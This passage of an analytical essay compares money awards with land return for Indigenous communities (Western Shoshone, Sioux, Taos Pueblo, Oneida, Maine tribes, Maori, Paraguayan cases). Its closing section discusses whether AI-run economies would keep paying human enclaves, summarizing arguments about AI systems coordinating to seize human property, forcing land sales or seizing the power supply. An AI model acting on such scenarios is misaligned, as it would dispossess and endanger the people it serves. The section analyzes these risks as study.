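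A later case, *Timbisha Shoshone Tribe v. Salazar* (2011), made the Western Shoshone's position look even worse. People who claimed to lead the Timbisha Shoshone, one of the tribes with an interest in the award, argued that the fund was tribal property and that Congress could not give it to individuals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument. It read *Dann* as holding that the deposit had ended the tribe's title to the land, but held that nobody acquired a property right in the money until the government distributed it.

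On this view, the Western Shoshone had lost their land when the money was deposited but did not yet own the money. An appeals court vacated the ruling in 2012 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to represent the tribe, so it no longer has legal force. Still, its reasoning followed fairly naturally from earlier cases, so a guarantee should state that the land does not change hands before the community owns the payment.

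### How Congress paid the Western Shoshone

The fund grew to $142,472,644 by June 2003, more than five times the original award. In 2004 Congress passed the Western Shoshone Claims Distribution Act, which ordered the Interior Department to divide all of this money equally among individuals, leaving none for the tribes' governments. Another fund of about $1.4 million, from a claim about the government's bookkeeping, went into a trust for education.

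To receive a share, a person had to be a US citizen, have at least one-quarter Western Shoshone ancestry, and be alive on the day the Act became law. Congress did not use the tribes' own membership lists. About 6,500 people would each receive roughly $22,000. The department planned to send the first payments in early 2011.

The number of Western Shoshone who wanted payment is disputed. From the Bureau of Indian Affairs' first hearing on the question in 1980 onward, a large part of the community told the government they were in favour. The tribal councils were more reluctant because they wanted land. All four of the main successor tribes opposed payment as late as the early 1990s, but by 2002 only the Yomba council was still opposed, according to the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs' *Providing for the Use and Distribution of the Funds Awarded* (2003). The Te-Moak council supported payment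 in 1997, withdrew its support in 2000 and restored it in 2002.

A group of members called the Western Shoshone Steering Committee also organised votes. In 2002, its supporters reported about 1,600 votes for payment and 150 against, from fewer than a third of the people who would be eligible. The Interior Department told Congress that the bill reflected the wishes of the "vast majority".

Six Democrats on the House Committee on Resources dissented from its report, *Western Shoshone Claims Distribution Act* (2003). They called the vote a "straw poll" and noted that nobody had documented who could vote or how the organisers counted the ballots. The department had promised them evidence of majority support but had sent nothing fifteen weeks later. They also wanted the government to discuss giving the tribes more land. The committee approved the bill by 21 votes to 14, and the full House later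 passed it on a voice vote.

The dissenters were right about the evidence, but that does not mean most members opposed payment. Werner (2004), in *House passes long-stalled bill to pay Western Shoshone for land*, also described an "apparent majority" in favour. Most of those who cared enough to vote probably wanted the money. An official secret ballot, with land as one of the options, could have settled the matter for a tiny fraction of $142 million.

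### What international bodies made of it

The Dann sisters took their case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which hears complaints against states in the Americas. In 2002 the Commission found that the United States had violated their rights to property, a fair hearing and, as ICT reported, equality before the law. Among other things, it was concerned that the claims process had treated Western Shoshone title as extinguished without properly trying the question. The Te-Moak and the government had largely assumed that the title was lost and litigated its value. The Commission recommended that the United States give the Danns an effective remedy.

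Congress passed the distribution Act less than two years later. In 2006 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors a treaty the United States has ratified, used its urgent procedure to call on the government to stop its actions against the Western Shoshone and begin a dialogue with them. The committee was concerned about mining, plans to store nuclear waste, and the fees and livestock seizures the government had imposed on people who grazed animals without permits.

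The government did not accept that the courts' decisions were open to question, and neither body could force it to. Their findings help the Western Shoshone mainly as an argument, by showing that someone can examine the case carefully and conclude that the award did not fairly settle who owned the land. That conclusion is difficult to argue in an American court after Dann.

### Why an offer of money can harden a refusal

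Economists usually expect people to be more willing to accept something when they are paid more for it. Several studies have found exceptions, which may help explain why Sioux leaders have not become more willing to settle as the fund has grown.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They gave each participant one of several versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version, the participant's own side gave up something that many of its people consider sacred, such as land for the settlers or the right of return for the refugees. Another version added a material benefit, such as money. In a third, the other side also made a painful symbolic concession.

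Among participants who thought their side should never give up the thing in question, those who saw a deal with an added monetary benefit reported more anger or disgust and more support for violent opposition than those who saw the basic deal. Participants who did not hold the issue sacred did not react to the money in this way. Among those who did, the symbolic concession reduced opposition.

This fits the Sioux case fairly well. An offer of money for a sacred place can feel like an insult, and a larger sum makes it worse. The result for symbolic concessions also suggests why calling the money "back rent" might matter more than increasing it, since the government would be admitting that it had been using someone else's land.

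The deals were hypothetical, however, and expressing anger on a questionnaire is not the same as turning down a cheque. A later study in Iran found a similar backlash among a minority who treated the country's nuclear programme as sacred, but many of the same researchers conducted it. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) found that people who say they would never trade something often change their minds when asked to think of exceptions.

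Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports 1993 interviews with 305 residents of the area around Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. About 51 percent said they would accept the site. When the researchers asked the same people to suppose that parliament had also decided to pay every resident between roughly $2,200 and $6,500 a year, support fell to 25 percent. The researchers then raised the offer to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.

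Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had displaced a sense of civic duty, so residents were less willing to do something unpleasant for money than for their country. Residents may instead have taken the payment as a sign that the site was dangerous, but few said so when the researchers asked. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because everyone considered the site as a duty before they considered payment.

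A survey in Nevada by Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) found that offering tax rebates did little to change support for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, which is on land the Western Shoshone claim. In Wolfenschiessen, the villagers later backed the project when it came with benefits for the community, but voters in the wider canton rejected it in 1995 and 2002. People may respond differently to a real offer they have had time to discuss than to a survey question.

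The Swiss result is less relevant to the Sioux than it first appears, because the villagers had a duty that money could displace, whereas the Sioux never thought they had a duty to give up the Black Hills. The study does suggest that a taker seeking a community's consent should be careful about opening with a price. Members of a community also may not all share the same sacred values. The Western Shoshone were strongly attached to their land too, and many still voted for the payment.

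### What the refusals preserved, and at whose expense

Refusing the award did not give the Sioux any authority over the Black Hills, where state and federal law apply as before, and it would not help them resist another taking. The tribes still have governments and members, but they would probably have kept both if they had accepted the money for common use. The refusal did preserve a political claim. The Sioux can still tell Congress that the dispute is unfinished, and their case is more persuasive because they have turned down money they badly need for more than four decades.

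The refusal has also kept the fund intact, so a large sum is still available as part of a settlement. But the claim has not yet led to the return of any of the land that the award was for.

The Western Shoshone preserved less than the Sioux. After 1985 they no longer had a legal claim that American courts would recognise, and after 2004 they no longer had a common fund. Their tribal governments could not stop the distribution and received no share of the land award. The difference seems to be mostly political. The Sioux councils stayed united against payment, while most Western Shoshone councils came to support it, and Nevada's senators were willing to sponsor a bill. Two cases are too few to show that unity made the difference, but there is no obvious legal reason why Congress could not treat the Sioux the same way.

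Refusing the money is harder on an elderly member than on the tribe. A tribe can wait, because it expects to exist in a hundred years and its money earns interest in the meantime. If the tribes accept the award in 2050, they will have lost little, but a woman on Pine Ridge who is 75 now will have gone without heating repairs or a visit to her grandchildren for the sake of a claim she may not believe in. The members who sued in 2009 were not necessarily less loyal to the Black Hills than their leaders. Some of them may have thought that the Hills were gone, and the legal position would have given them good reason to think so.

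It might be possible to help such people without abandoning the claim. If the fund holds $1.4 billion and earns 4 percent, it produces $56 million a year. Split among 150,000 people, that is only about $370 each, but it could pay for a good deal of care for the elderly. However, spending even the interest might count as accepting the award. Congress could prevent this by stating in law that using the money does not waive any rights.

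The House committee's draft for the Western Shoshone included a clause of this kind, which said that taking a share would not waive any existing rights under the 1863 treaty. The Interior Department, commenting on an earlier bill, had asked for wording that left the courts' final decisions about those rights undisturbed. That wording would have made the clause nearly useless for recovering land. The Act that Congress passed in 2004 omitted the clause.

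## Compare payment with the return of land

Many of the Sioux and Western Shoshone leaders who turned down money wanted land instead, which the Indian Claims Commission had no power to return. Congress can return land, and in 1970 it returned a sacred lake to Taos Pueblo, a Native community in New Mexico that had been trying to recover it since 1906.

A government can "return" land by giving people a permit to use it, by giving them ordinary ownership, or by restoring it as territory where their own law applies. A comparison of land with money should therefore specify which rights come with the land.

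### Blue Lake

The people of Taos had held ceremonies at Blue Lake for centuries when President Theodore Roosevelt made the surrounding mountains part of a national forest. *Righting a Wrong* (White, 2020) traces the compromises that followed. A 1927 agreement gave the Pueblo privacy for its ceremonies and a say over camping and visitors' permits. In 1940 the Forest Service issued a special permit covering 30,000 acres, and by the early 1960s it had banned all fishing and camping around the lake. The Pueblo now had many of the practical benefits of ownership, but only as long as the Forest Service allowed them.

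The Pueblo hesitated to go to the Indian Claims Commission, but eventually filed a claim, hoping at least to prove its case. According to the White House's *H.R. 471 Declares Certain Lands in Carson National Forest are Held in Trust* (1970), the Commission found that the government had taken the land without compensation. In 1965 the Commission ruled that the Pueblo was entitled to nearly $300,000. The Pueblo immediately offered to waive the award in exchange for the land around the lake. The government refused because it did not want to set a precedent for returning land instead of paying.

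The Forest Service argued that a transfer was unnecessary because the Pueblo already had full access to the land and control over it. New Mexico History's *The Final Battle* describes a bill from Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who took a similar view, that would have let the Pueblo use 48,000 acres without giving it the trust title it wanted. But if the Pueblo already controlled the land, the Forest Service would have lost little by giving it up. The agency's long resistance suggests that both sides knew the title mattered.

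The House passed bills to return the land in 1966, 1967 and 1968, but the Senate blocked them. In December 1970 the Senate passed such a bill by 70 votes to 12, and President Nixon signed it.

*Public Law 91-550* (U.S. Congress, 1970) placed about 48,000 acres in trust as part of the Pueblo's reservation. Outsiders may enter only with the tribe's consent and for purposes compatible with keeping the land a wilderness. The Pueblo may hold ceremonies there, hunt, fish, graze its livestock and cut wood for its members' personal use, but it may not build houses or sell timber. The Secretary of the Interior is responsible for conservation and can regulate even the permitted uses.

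This passes most of the first part of the test for autonomy, since a stranger needs the Pueblo's permission to be there. But Congress decided what the land was for and kept its power to take it again. The restriction on use probably mattered little to the Pueblo, which wanted to keep the place wild anyway, but a community that needed somewhere to live would find the same terms much harder to accept.

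The Act directed the Commission to decide how much of the land's value should count against the Pueblo's money claims. Congress permitted something close to the exchange the government had refused five years earlier. The Pueblo took another 26 years to recover an adjoining area called the "Path of Life", which is integral to the lake's cultural importance, according to *Taos Pueblo celebrates return of ancestral land* (2020).

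### Buying back a reservation

A community that has only money could try to buy back its old land on the open market, as the Oneida Indian Nation of New York did in 1997 and 1998. The outcome is a clear test of whether a community can use money to regain self-government.

A 1794 treaty acknowledged the Oneidas' reservation of about 300,000 acres. New York kept buying land from them, even though federal law barred such sales without federal approval. By 1920 the New York Oneidas had only 32 acres left. Decades later, the tribe bought several parcels in the city of Sherrill, inside the old reservation, where it ran a gas station, a convenience store and a textile business. It argued that buying the parcels back revived its ancient sovereignty over them and so exempted it from the city's property taxes.

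The Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the tribe in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation of New York* (2005). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the Oneidas had given up the reins of government long ago and "cannot regain them through open-market purchases". The tribe owned the parcels it had bought, but New York's law and taxes still applied to them. The Oneidas had not used a compensation award to buy the land, but nothing in the Court's reasoning suggests that doing so would have changed the result.

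Ginsburg relied partly on the passage of time. New York and its towns had governed the area for two centuries, and the tribe had not sued to recover its land until the 1970s. She also worried about the practical consequences. More than 99 percent of the area's residents were not Indian, and the tribe's roughly 17,000 acres were scattered across two counties. Changing which government was in charge with each purchase would create a "checkerboard" of state and tribal jurisdiction. The tribe might next claim exemption from zoning rules that protected its neighbours.

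The argument about delay seems unfair. When the Oneidas sued two counties in 1970 for damages over a sale in 1795, the lower federal courts dismissed the case, and the tribe had to go to the Supreme Court just to establish that federal courts could hear it. The checkerboard is a better objection, because neighbours need to know whose rules apply to the lot next door. But Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that this case was only about taxes, and he thought the state would keep its zoning power anyway. He also argued that only Congress can reduce a reservation, and that the tribe had fully respected innocent landowners by buying the land from them.

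The Court left the Oneidas' claim for damages undisturbed, so the tribe could still seek money for the loss of its reservation, even though buying the land back would not restore its government there. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected the damages claim too, using reasoning similar to the Court's.

### The federal trust process

Ginsburg did offer the tribe another option. A 1934 law lets the Secretary of the Interior take land into trust for a tribe, which exempts the land from state and local taxes. The Secretary must first consider the tribe's need for the land, its planned use, the taxes that local governments would lose, and possible conflicts over jurisdiction.

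The Oneidas applied six days after the decision. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Amendment to the May 20, 2008 Record of Decision* (2013), they asked the department to accept about 17,370 acres, and in 2008 it agreed to accept 13,003.89. New York State, local governments and citizens' groups filed five lawsuits to stop the department from accepting the land.

While these were pending, the Supreme Court ruled in another tribe's case that the main part of the 1934 Act covered only tribes that were "under federal jurisdiction" in that year. A judge sent the Oneida decision back so the department could show that the Oneidas qualified. Historians for both sides wrote reports. The department relied mainly on a vote it had held among the Oneidas in 1936 under the Act, but also cited the cloth that the United States still sent them under the 1794 treaty.

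In 2013 the tribe reached a settlement with the state and two counties, which then withdrew from the litigation. Madison County Courier's *Agreement Gives Oneida Nation Exclusive Gaming Rights* (2013) reports that the tribe accepted a cap of about 25,000 acres and agreed to share gambling revenue in return for exclusive casino rights in central New York. Officials signed the trust documents in August 2014, more than nine years after the application.

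The remaining opponents lost their appeal. Carney (2016), writing for the appeals court, stated that the trust decision had given the tribe jurisdiction over about 13,000 acres. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Land Acquisitions; Oneida Indian Nation, Madison and Oneida Counties, New York* (2023) records approval for another 269.5 acres.

A tribe can therefore use money to gain jurisdiction over land, but only if an owner is willing to sell and the government that holds power over the tribe then decides in its favour. The Oneidas also had a casino business to bargain with. Even if they reached the cap, they would recover only about 8 percent of the reservation that the 1794 treaty acknowledged.

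Several Sioux tribes have used the same process in the Black Hills. In 2012 they paid a ranching family $9 million for about 1,940 acres at Pe' Sla, a high prairie that is one of their sacred sites. Some Sioux disliked paying for land they considered stolen, but the owners had planned to auction it and another buyer might have built there. The federal government took the land into trust in 2016. The Sioux now hold this small part of the Black Hills as tribal territory and have not taken any money from the award.

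The price was about $4,600 an acre. If the Black Hills fund holds $1.4 billion, it could buy roughly 300,000 acres at that price, or 4 percent of the 7.3 million acres that Congress took in 1877. This is an overestimate, because a buyer known to have $1.4 billion would push prices up. The national forest is also not for sale.

### Maine's land fund

In the 1970s, the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot tribes claimed up to two-thirds of Maine. Like the Oneidas, they argued that a state had acquired their land without the federal approval required by law. The claim was strong enough to make banks and bond buyers nervous about land titles, which gave the tribes more bargaining power than most tribes had.

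Under the Maine Indian Claims Settlement Act of 1980, the federal government paid $81.5 million, of which $54.5 million was for buying land and $27 million went into a trust fund for the two tribes. A smaller group, the Houlton Band of Maliseets, received $900,000 of the land fund. Each of the two tribes could acquire up to 150,000 acres as "Indian territory". If they bought all 300,000 acres, they would have about $180 to spend per acre. In return, Congress retroactively approved the old land transfers and extinguished the tribes' claims to the rest of the state.

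The settlement avoided the Oneidas' later problem by setting the status of the new land in advance. If a tribe bought land in the designated areas by a deadline, the United States would hold it in trust. But the tribes accepted much of Maine's jurisdiction. State law generally applies on their land, and their governments have many of the powers and duties of a Maine town. The tribes kept control of "internal tribal matters", which include membership, elections and who may live on the reservation. Later federal laws that benefit tribes do not apply in Maine if they would interfere with the state's jurisdiction, unless Congress specifically includes Maine.

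The two tribes therefore regained far more land than the Oneidas but have less authority over it than most tribes have on trust land. They easily meet the second and third parts of the test but only partly meet the first. The bargain may still have been reasonable in 1980, because Congress could have ended their claims on worse terms.

Maine's law also has an unusual provision that requires the state to find that there is no reasonable alternative before it takes land on either tribe's original reservation. The tribe cannot refuse the taking, but instead of money it can demand land of equal value next to the reservation, which then becomes part of the reservation. This is a much better model for a guarantee than market value alone.

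### Restitution in international law

Article 28 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples covers land that others took or damaged without a people's free, prior and informed consent. The first remedy is restitution, with fair compensation if restitution is not possible. Unless the people agree otherwise, compensation can be land "equal in quality, size and legal status", money or other redress.

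Article 28's reference to legal status would help a community in the Oneidas' position, because replacing reservation land with the same acreage of taxable farmland would not meet that standard. But the article also allows monetary compensation and doesn't specify who decides whether returning the land is possible, so a government that would rather pay could easily say that it isn't.

In the late nineteenth century, Paraguay sold much of its Chaco region to foreign investors. Cattle ranches later covered the land of the Yakye Axa and Sawhoyamaxa communities, and members of both ended up living beside a highway. In *Yakye Axa v. Paraguay* (2005), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that indigenous claims do not automatically override those of private owners. A state may provide other land or money if it has concrete and justified reasons for not returning the original land. But it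 must reach agreement with the community on the substitute, and the compensation must reflect what the land means to them.

In *Sawhoyamaxa v. Paraguay* (2006), Paraguay gave three reasons for not returning the land: the owners had held registered title for a long time, they were using the land productively, and a treaty with Germany protected the German investor who owned it. The court rejected all three. It reasoned that if long ownership and productive use were sufficient reasons, communities could hardly ever recover land that someone else had developed. The treaty allowed Paraguay to expropriate property for a public purpose if it paid compensation.

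The Yakye Axa and the Sawhoyamaxa both waited years for land after winning in court. Paraguay had three years to hand over land in each case and missed both deadlines. It bought substitute land for the Yakye Axa in 2012, but the community could not move there for years because there was no usable road. Returning the Sawhoyamaxa's land required a compensated taking from a rancher, and Congress passed the law to expropriate the 14,404 hectares in 2014, eight years after the judgment.

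### Land for land in New Zealand

*Belated Justice* (Wishart, 2001) compares the Indian Claims Commission with New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which has heard Maori claims against the government since 1975. The Tribunal can recommend that the government return land as well as pay money. Its recommendations usually do not bind the government, but they have led to negotiated settlements.

Colonial authorities confiscated about 1.2 million acres from the Waikato-Tainui people after invading the Waikato in 1863. The tribe settled its claim in 1995 by negotiating directly with the government. Its negotiators insisted that because land was taken, land should be given back. They obtained a formal apology and a package of land and money worth NZ$170 million. The land covered only about 3 percent of the confiscated area, but it was valuable and included the campus of the University of Waikato, which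 now rents it from the tribe with government money.

Waikato-Tainui invests its funds centrally and spends the dividends on education and other needs. The tribe has a permanent income and a strong position in the region, but no jurisdiction comparable to a reservation's. New Zealand law still applies to students on the campus. The settlement restored land as an asset, and the tribe's influence comes from being a large landlord represented by a single body.

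In an earlier case at Orakei, in Auckland, the Tribunal considered owning enough land to be part of self-government. It recommended returning 124 acres and creating a NZ$3 million development fund. In Wishart's account, this established that a settlement should secure a tribe's economic base and thereby restore its *rangatiratanga*, or chiefly authority, even if it falls far short of what the tribe lost. This has some merit, because a council with no income has trouble governing. But money in a well-run common fund could also provide an income, so this argument for returning land is weaker than the argument from jurisdiction.

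Wishart prefers the New Zealand system, but he notes that Maori were 14 percent of New Zealand's population when he wrote, while Native Americans were 1 percent of the US population. Maori protesters had also occupied land and marched on Parliament. A tribunal with the same powers might have achieved less for a group with fewer votes.

The table compares the legal position of the land in these cases.

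| Land | How the community got it | Whose law applies there |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Lake | Congress returned it | Tribal and federal, with strict limits on use |
| Oneida purchases before trust | The tribe bought it | State and local |
| Oneida purchases in trust | The federal government accepted it | Tribal and federal, subject to the 2013 settlement |
| Pe' Sla | Tribes bought it, then the federal government accepted it | Tribal and federal |
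| Maine tribes' new territory | The tribes bought it with settlement money | Mostly state, except for internal tribal matters |
| Waikato-Tainui settlement land | The government returned it | National and local |

### People who live there now

The most serious objection to returning land is that other people may have built their lives on it. Ginsburg noted that a lower court had refused to let the Oneidas evict 20,000 private landowners. Most of those people had done nothing wrong, and removing them would repeat the injury that returning the land was supposed to repair.

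American settlements have mostly used public land or land bought from willing sellers, so they have rarely dispossessed private owners. At Blue Lake, people with grazing or other permits could apply to renew them as before, or let the Pueblo buy them out on agreed terms. The Pueblo had to use its own funds for the buyouts, even though it was the victim of the original taking. New Zealand protects private owners even more firmly. Since 1993 the Tribunal has been unable to recommend that the government acquire private land for a settlement. Some claimants have also wanted to protect private owners. In 1995 a Maori trust board withdrew its claim to a private plot because the current owners had bought it in good faith.

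The Inter-American approach gives the community more, since a private title does not end the community's claim and the state may have to expropriate the land from its owner. Expropriation is easier to justify when the owner is an absentee investor than a family on a small farm. As Radin's distinction suggests, money can replace land held only as an investment much better than it can replace a home.

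### Cost

Returning public land need not cost a government much cash, although it loses whatever income the land produced. To return private land, the government has to pay today's price for land that it or its settlers may have obtained for almost nothing. In a case that Ginsburg cited, the heirs of an Indian woman sought land in Omaha worth over $1 million. She had received federal land certificates worth $150, and someone had obtained them from her illegally and used them to claim the land. In 1892 the Supreme Court held that justice required only repayment of what the certificates had been worth.

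New Zealand limited its costs by not trying to pay for everything. In the 1990s the government planned to spend no more than NZ$1 billion on all historical claims. Waikato-Tainui's settlement entitled the tribe to 17 percent of the total if the government exceeded that limit, as it later did. This clause let the tribe settle early without worrying that later claimants would get a much better deal.

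In 1965 the government feared that returning Blue Lake would set an expensive precedent, a fear that now looks exaggerated. Congress has since returned other land, but a scholar whom Wishart cites called the amount "minuscule" compared with what tribes lost.

### Land that has changed

Some land is no longer worth returning. The Three Affiliated Tribes could not farm their bottomlands if they got them back, because the Garrison reservoir covers them. Article 28 would allow substitute land in this case, but there was no similar land at Fort Berthold.

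A settlement can sometimes restore particular uses of land and water instead. The Ngai Tahu, who lost almost all of New Zealand's South Island, accepted NZ$170 million in 1997, along with an apology and rights to 32 customary fishing grounds. They also got 72 waterside camps for gathering food and the first right to buy surplus government land. This right costs the government little and lets the tribe rebuild its holdings over decades without displacing anyone. About 93 percent of the tribe approved the settlement.

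American courts often treat development as a reason not to return land. In *Sherrill*, Ginsburg cited the increased value of the Oneidas' former land and its transformation from wilderness into part of a city. The Inter-American Court gave less weight to such changes in *Sawhoyamaxa*. Its approach is better for a protected community, because a rule that lets a taker keep land once it has changed encourages him to build quickly and prolong the litigation. A guarantee could prevent this by forbidding construction on disputed land until the claim is resolved, and by stating that anything a taker builds in the meantime does not count against returning the land.

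## Judge whether AI-run systems would keep paying

Communities that won land or money from a stronger party usually had something that party wanted. Congress created the Indian Claims Commission partly to reward Native soldiers, and Maori had enough votes to matter in New Zealand. If AI systems did most of the work, paid most of the taxes and fought the wars, the people of a human enclave might have no such leverage. Payment for their land would then depend on what the people or systems running the economy gained by paying.

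Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to stop answering to people they no longer need. Other writers think people could keep their property even after they are no longer useful, because AI systems would have their own reasons to keep property secure. No AI system legally owns anything today, so both sides argue from human history and simple models.

### Why AI owners might respect human property

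Assadi makes the optimistic case in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, so his employer benefits from AI progress. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to check his assumptions carefully.

He would let AI systems with stable goals earn wages, refuse work, sign contracts and own property. They would eventually own most of the world's wealth, while people might do no work and live on rents and dividends. He thinks people's property would still be fairly safe. A complex economy needs secure property, because owners work and invest less if they expect to lose the proceeds. If some AI systems seized everything people owned, the other systems would fear that they were next and would work and invest less, leaving the thieves with less to buy. Even a system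 that cared nothing for people would therefore have a selfish reason not to rob them.

His main illustration is Alaska, whose private and state property he values at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that nobody else would feel their own property was safe afterwards.

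He also cites Russia after the 1917 revolution, when the Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation and requisitioned food from peasants. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. The country was also fighting a civil war, so the policy cannot account for the whole collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from the people who were running the factories and growing the grain. The case shows that robbing producers is disastrous, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when the owners produce nothing.

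The argument also needs several things to be true of AI systems:

- They develop gradually, so that they spend years working alongside people under the same property law.
- There are many of them, with different abilities, and none can manage without the rest.
- They cannot coordinate perfectly. If they could, they might agree to rob only people and trust one another to stop there.
- They do not hate people or want human land for its own sake.

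Assadi accepts that property rights would give little protection against a single system that rapidly overtook everyone else. This might happen if AI systems improved their own software faster and faster without more computer chips. He puts the chance at 5 to 10 percent but describes the estimates behind this debate as extremely noisy. He also points out that even perfectly rational parties may fail to coordinate because they hide what they know or cannot bind themselves to a promise. These are good reasons to doubt that all AI systems would act as one, but a smaller group whose members trusted one another could still do a lot of damage.

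### Owners who produce nothing

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 podcast interview, Filan questioned whether robbing people would frighten AI systems. A rule that protected only those who do useful work would exclude people without threatening any system that still had a job. Other Americans are similar enough to an Alaskan to imagine themselves in his place, but a hard-working AI system may not see itself in a retired human.

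Assadi replied that working systems will become obsolete too. Once better models replace them, they will be idle owners living on their savings, so they should not want a rule that lets others rob the idle. If a few systems were so advanced that they never expected to become obsolete, they might still depend on weaker ones, which could respond to a seizure by refusing to work for the same wages.

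Filan then asked about pigs, since by the same reasoning people who expect powerful AI should stop killing animals, to set a good example for systems that may one day have power over humans, and most people don't. Assadi answered that animals do not respect one another's lives either, and that most people have never considered the matter. But Filan pointed out that vegetarians are not a majority even among people who work on AI risk, which weakens the second answer.

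American history gives Filan some support. In Assadi's own account, President Jackson's removal of the Cherokees frightened other tribes, which made them less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars, but Assadi does not describe white landowners worrying about their farms. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Tee-Hit-Ton* that the government could take aboriginal land without paying also gave an Ohio farmer no reason to worry, because he held a different kind of title.

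An AI system might view an enclave in the same way. If the law had a separate category for human land, a system could see others take all of that land and conclude that its own savings were safe. Assadi's argument is stronger if people and AI systems hold the same kind of title, but a guarantee written specially for an enclave would tend to put its land in a separate category.

### When one breach leads to others

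Even if a seizure would be a mistake for every AI system, one of them might still try it. Filan suggested that each system might have a 0.5 percent chance of doing so. If 100 systems each acted independently, the chance that at least one tried would be about 39 percent. With 1,000 systems, it would be over 99 percent. Filan also suggested that after the first seizure, the other systems would have less reason to hold back.

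An attempt might not succeed. Assadi thought the other systems might police the offender to protect their own property, as he said the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. He conceded, though, that a chain reaction was "somewhat concerning".

The tribes' experience suggests that protection is most likely to fail at enforcement. Keeping miners out of the Black Hills would have required President Grant to use force against voters to protect people who could not vote, and he stopped trying. AI systems might likewise hesitate to punish a valuable trading partner to protect people with nothing to trade.

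A breach would also do more lasting harm than it does today. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, but someone who lives entirely on property and cannot find a job has no way to replace what she loses.

### Seizing land and forcing its sale

So far the argument has been about takers who pay nothing. Filan also asked about partial losses, since conquerors have often taken some of a people's land and left the rest.

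Assadi contrasted Jackson with Thomas Jefferson, who wanted the tribes to adopt modern farming so that they would need much less land, perhaps about 10 percent of it by Assadi's guess. Assadi, who said he was not an expert, understood Jefferson's plan as a "semi-coerced sale" of the rest. The tribes would receive ploughs or training, and the United States would recognise their borders around the remaining land, leaving them as semi-independent nations inside the country. Assadi called this policy economically rational but said he was not calling it just.

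This is a serious concession for anyone who hoped the argument would protect an enclave. A forced sale at a decent price need not frighten other owners, because they can see that the taker paid. The United States has used eminent domain throughout its modern history, and people still invest there.

An invented example shows how payment can change the taker's decision. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, and advanced AI systems could produce an extra 3 on the enclave's land. Weaker systems earn wages of 40 and would demand 10 percent more after an outright seizure, but only 1 percent more after a forced sale. Paying for the land costs the equivalent of 2 a year.

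| Advanced systems' choice | Extra output | Payment for the land | Extra wages | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the enclave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seize the land | 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Force a sale | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The fear that Assadi describes prevents the seizure, but the advanced systems still do best by forcing a sale. With other numbers, they might leave the enclave alone or seize it without paying. But a forced sale is the taker's best choice whenever payment calms other owners cheaply and the land is worth more to the taker than the price.

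AI systems that own property may also have little reason to support a right to refuse a sale. Assadi argues that even a system that only wanted paperclips could live peacefully under property law, working and investing to buy more of them. If someone forced that system to sell a warehouse at full market value, it could use the money to buy as many paperclips as before. It would want courts to enforce fair payment, but would lose almost nothing if they allowed forced sales. It might object to a forced sale of the computers it ran on, but it could support a special rule protecting those computers without supporting one for land.

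In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, Assadi's argument supports a liability rule much better than a property rule. Under his assumptions, a promise to pay would probably survive for a while, but a community's veto over the loss of its land would need some other protection. His risk estimate does not settle this, because he was asked about disasters such as extinction and human slavery, which would not include an enclave whose residents had all accepted payment and moved away. He put the risk of such disasters at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AI systems have property rights and perhaps twice as high if they don't.

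### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to own property and make contracts, but for a different reason. They think peace depends on people and AI systems continuing to gain from trade with each other. Assadi notes this difference, since his version is meant to work even when nobody wants to hire a human.

In the model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000, and the game ends. A side that trades gets 3 from each exchange but can trade again, and after 1,667 exchanges it has earned more than it would have by attacking. Ordinary contracts make repeated trade possible because a court can enforce each small bargain. One large promise never to attack would be unenforceable, since a successful attacker could destroy or capture the court.

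The model gives future gains the same value as present ones, although people usually value them less. Salib and Goldstein say that including this discount would generally only require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange counted for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would be worth more. Parties that traded many times a day would discount each exchange by far less, so the model can still work for them. An enclave that owned valuable land and sold very little would be in a worse position.

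People might keep trading with AI systems even after the systems became better at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half hour is worth $500. An AI system could similarly hire people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work.

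Whether AI-run systems would keep paying people depends on which resource is scarce. If the systems are short of chips, people are useful to them and don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so they would compete with the systems if energy were scarce. Salib and Goldstein write that AI systems would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Kulveit and colleagues also worry about competition for land and energy, which is where the argument for continued trade is weakest.

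People could also trade their land. Salib and Goldstein accept that this would keep the peace only until the land had changed hands, after which people would need something else to offer. A community that lived by selling its territory would therefore gradually lose its home and its neighbours' reason to trade with it.

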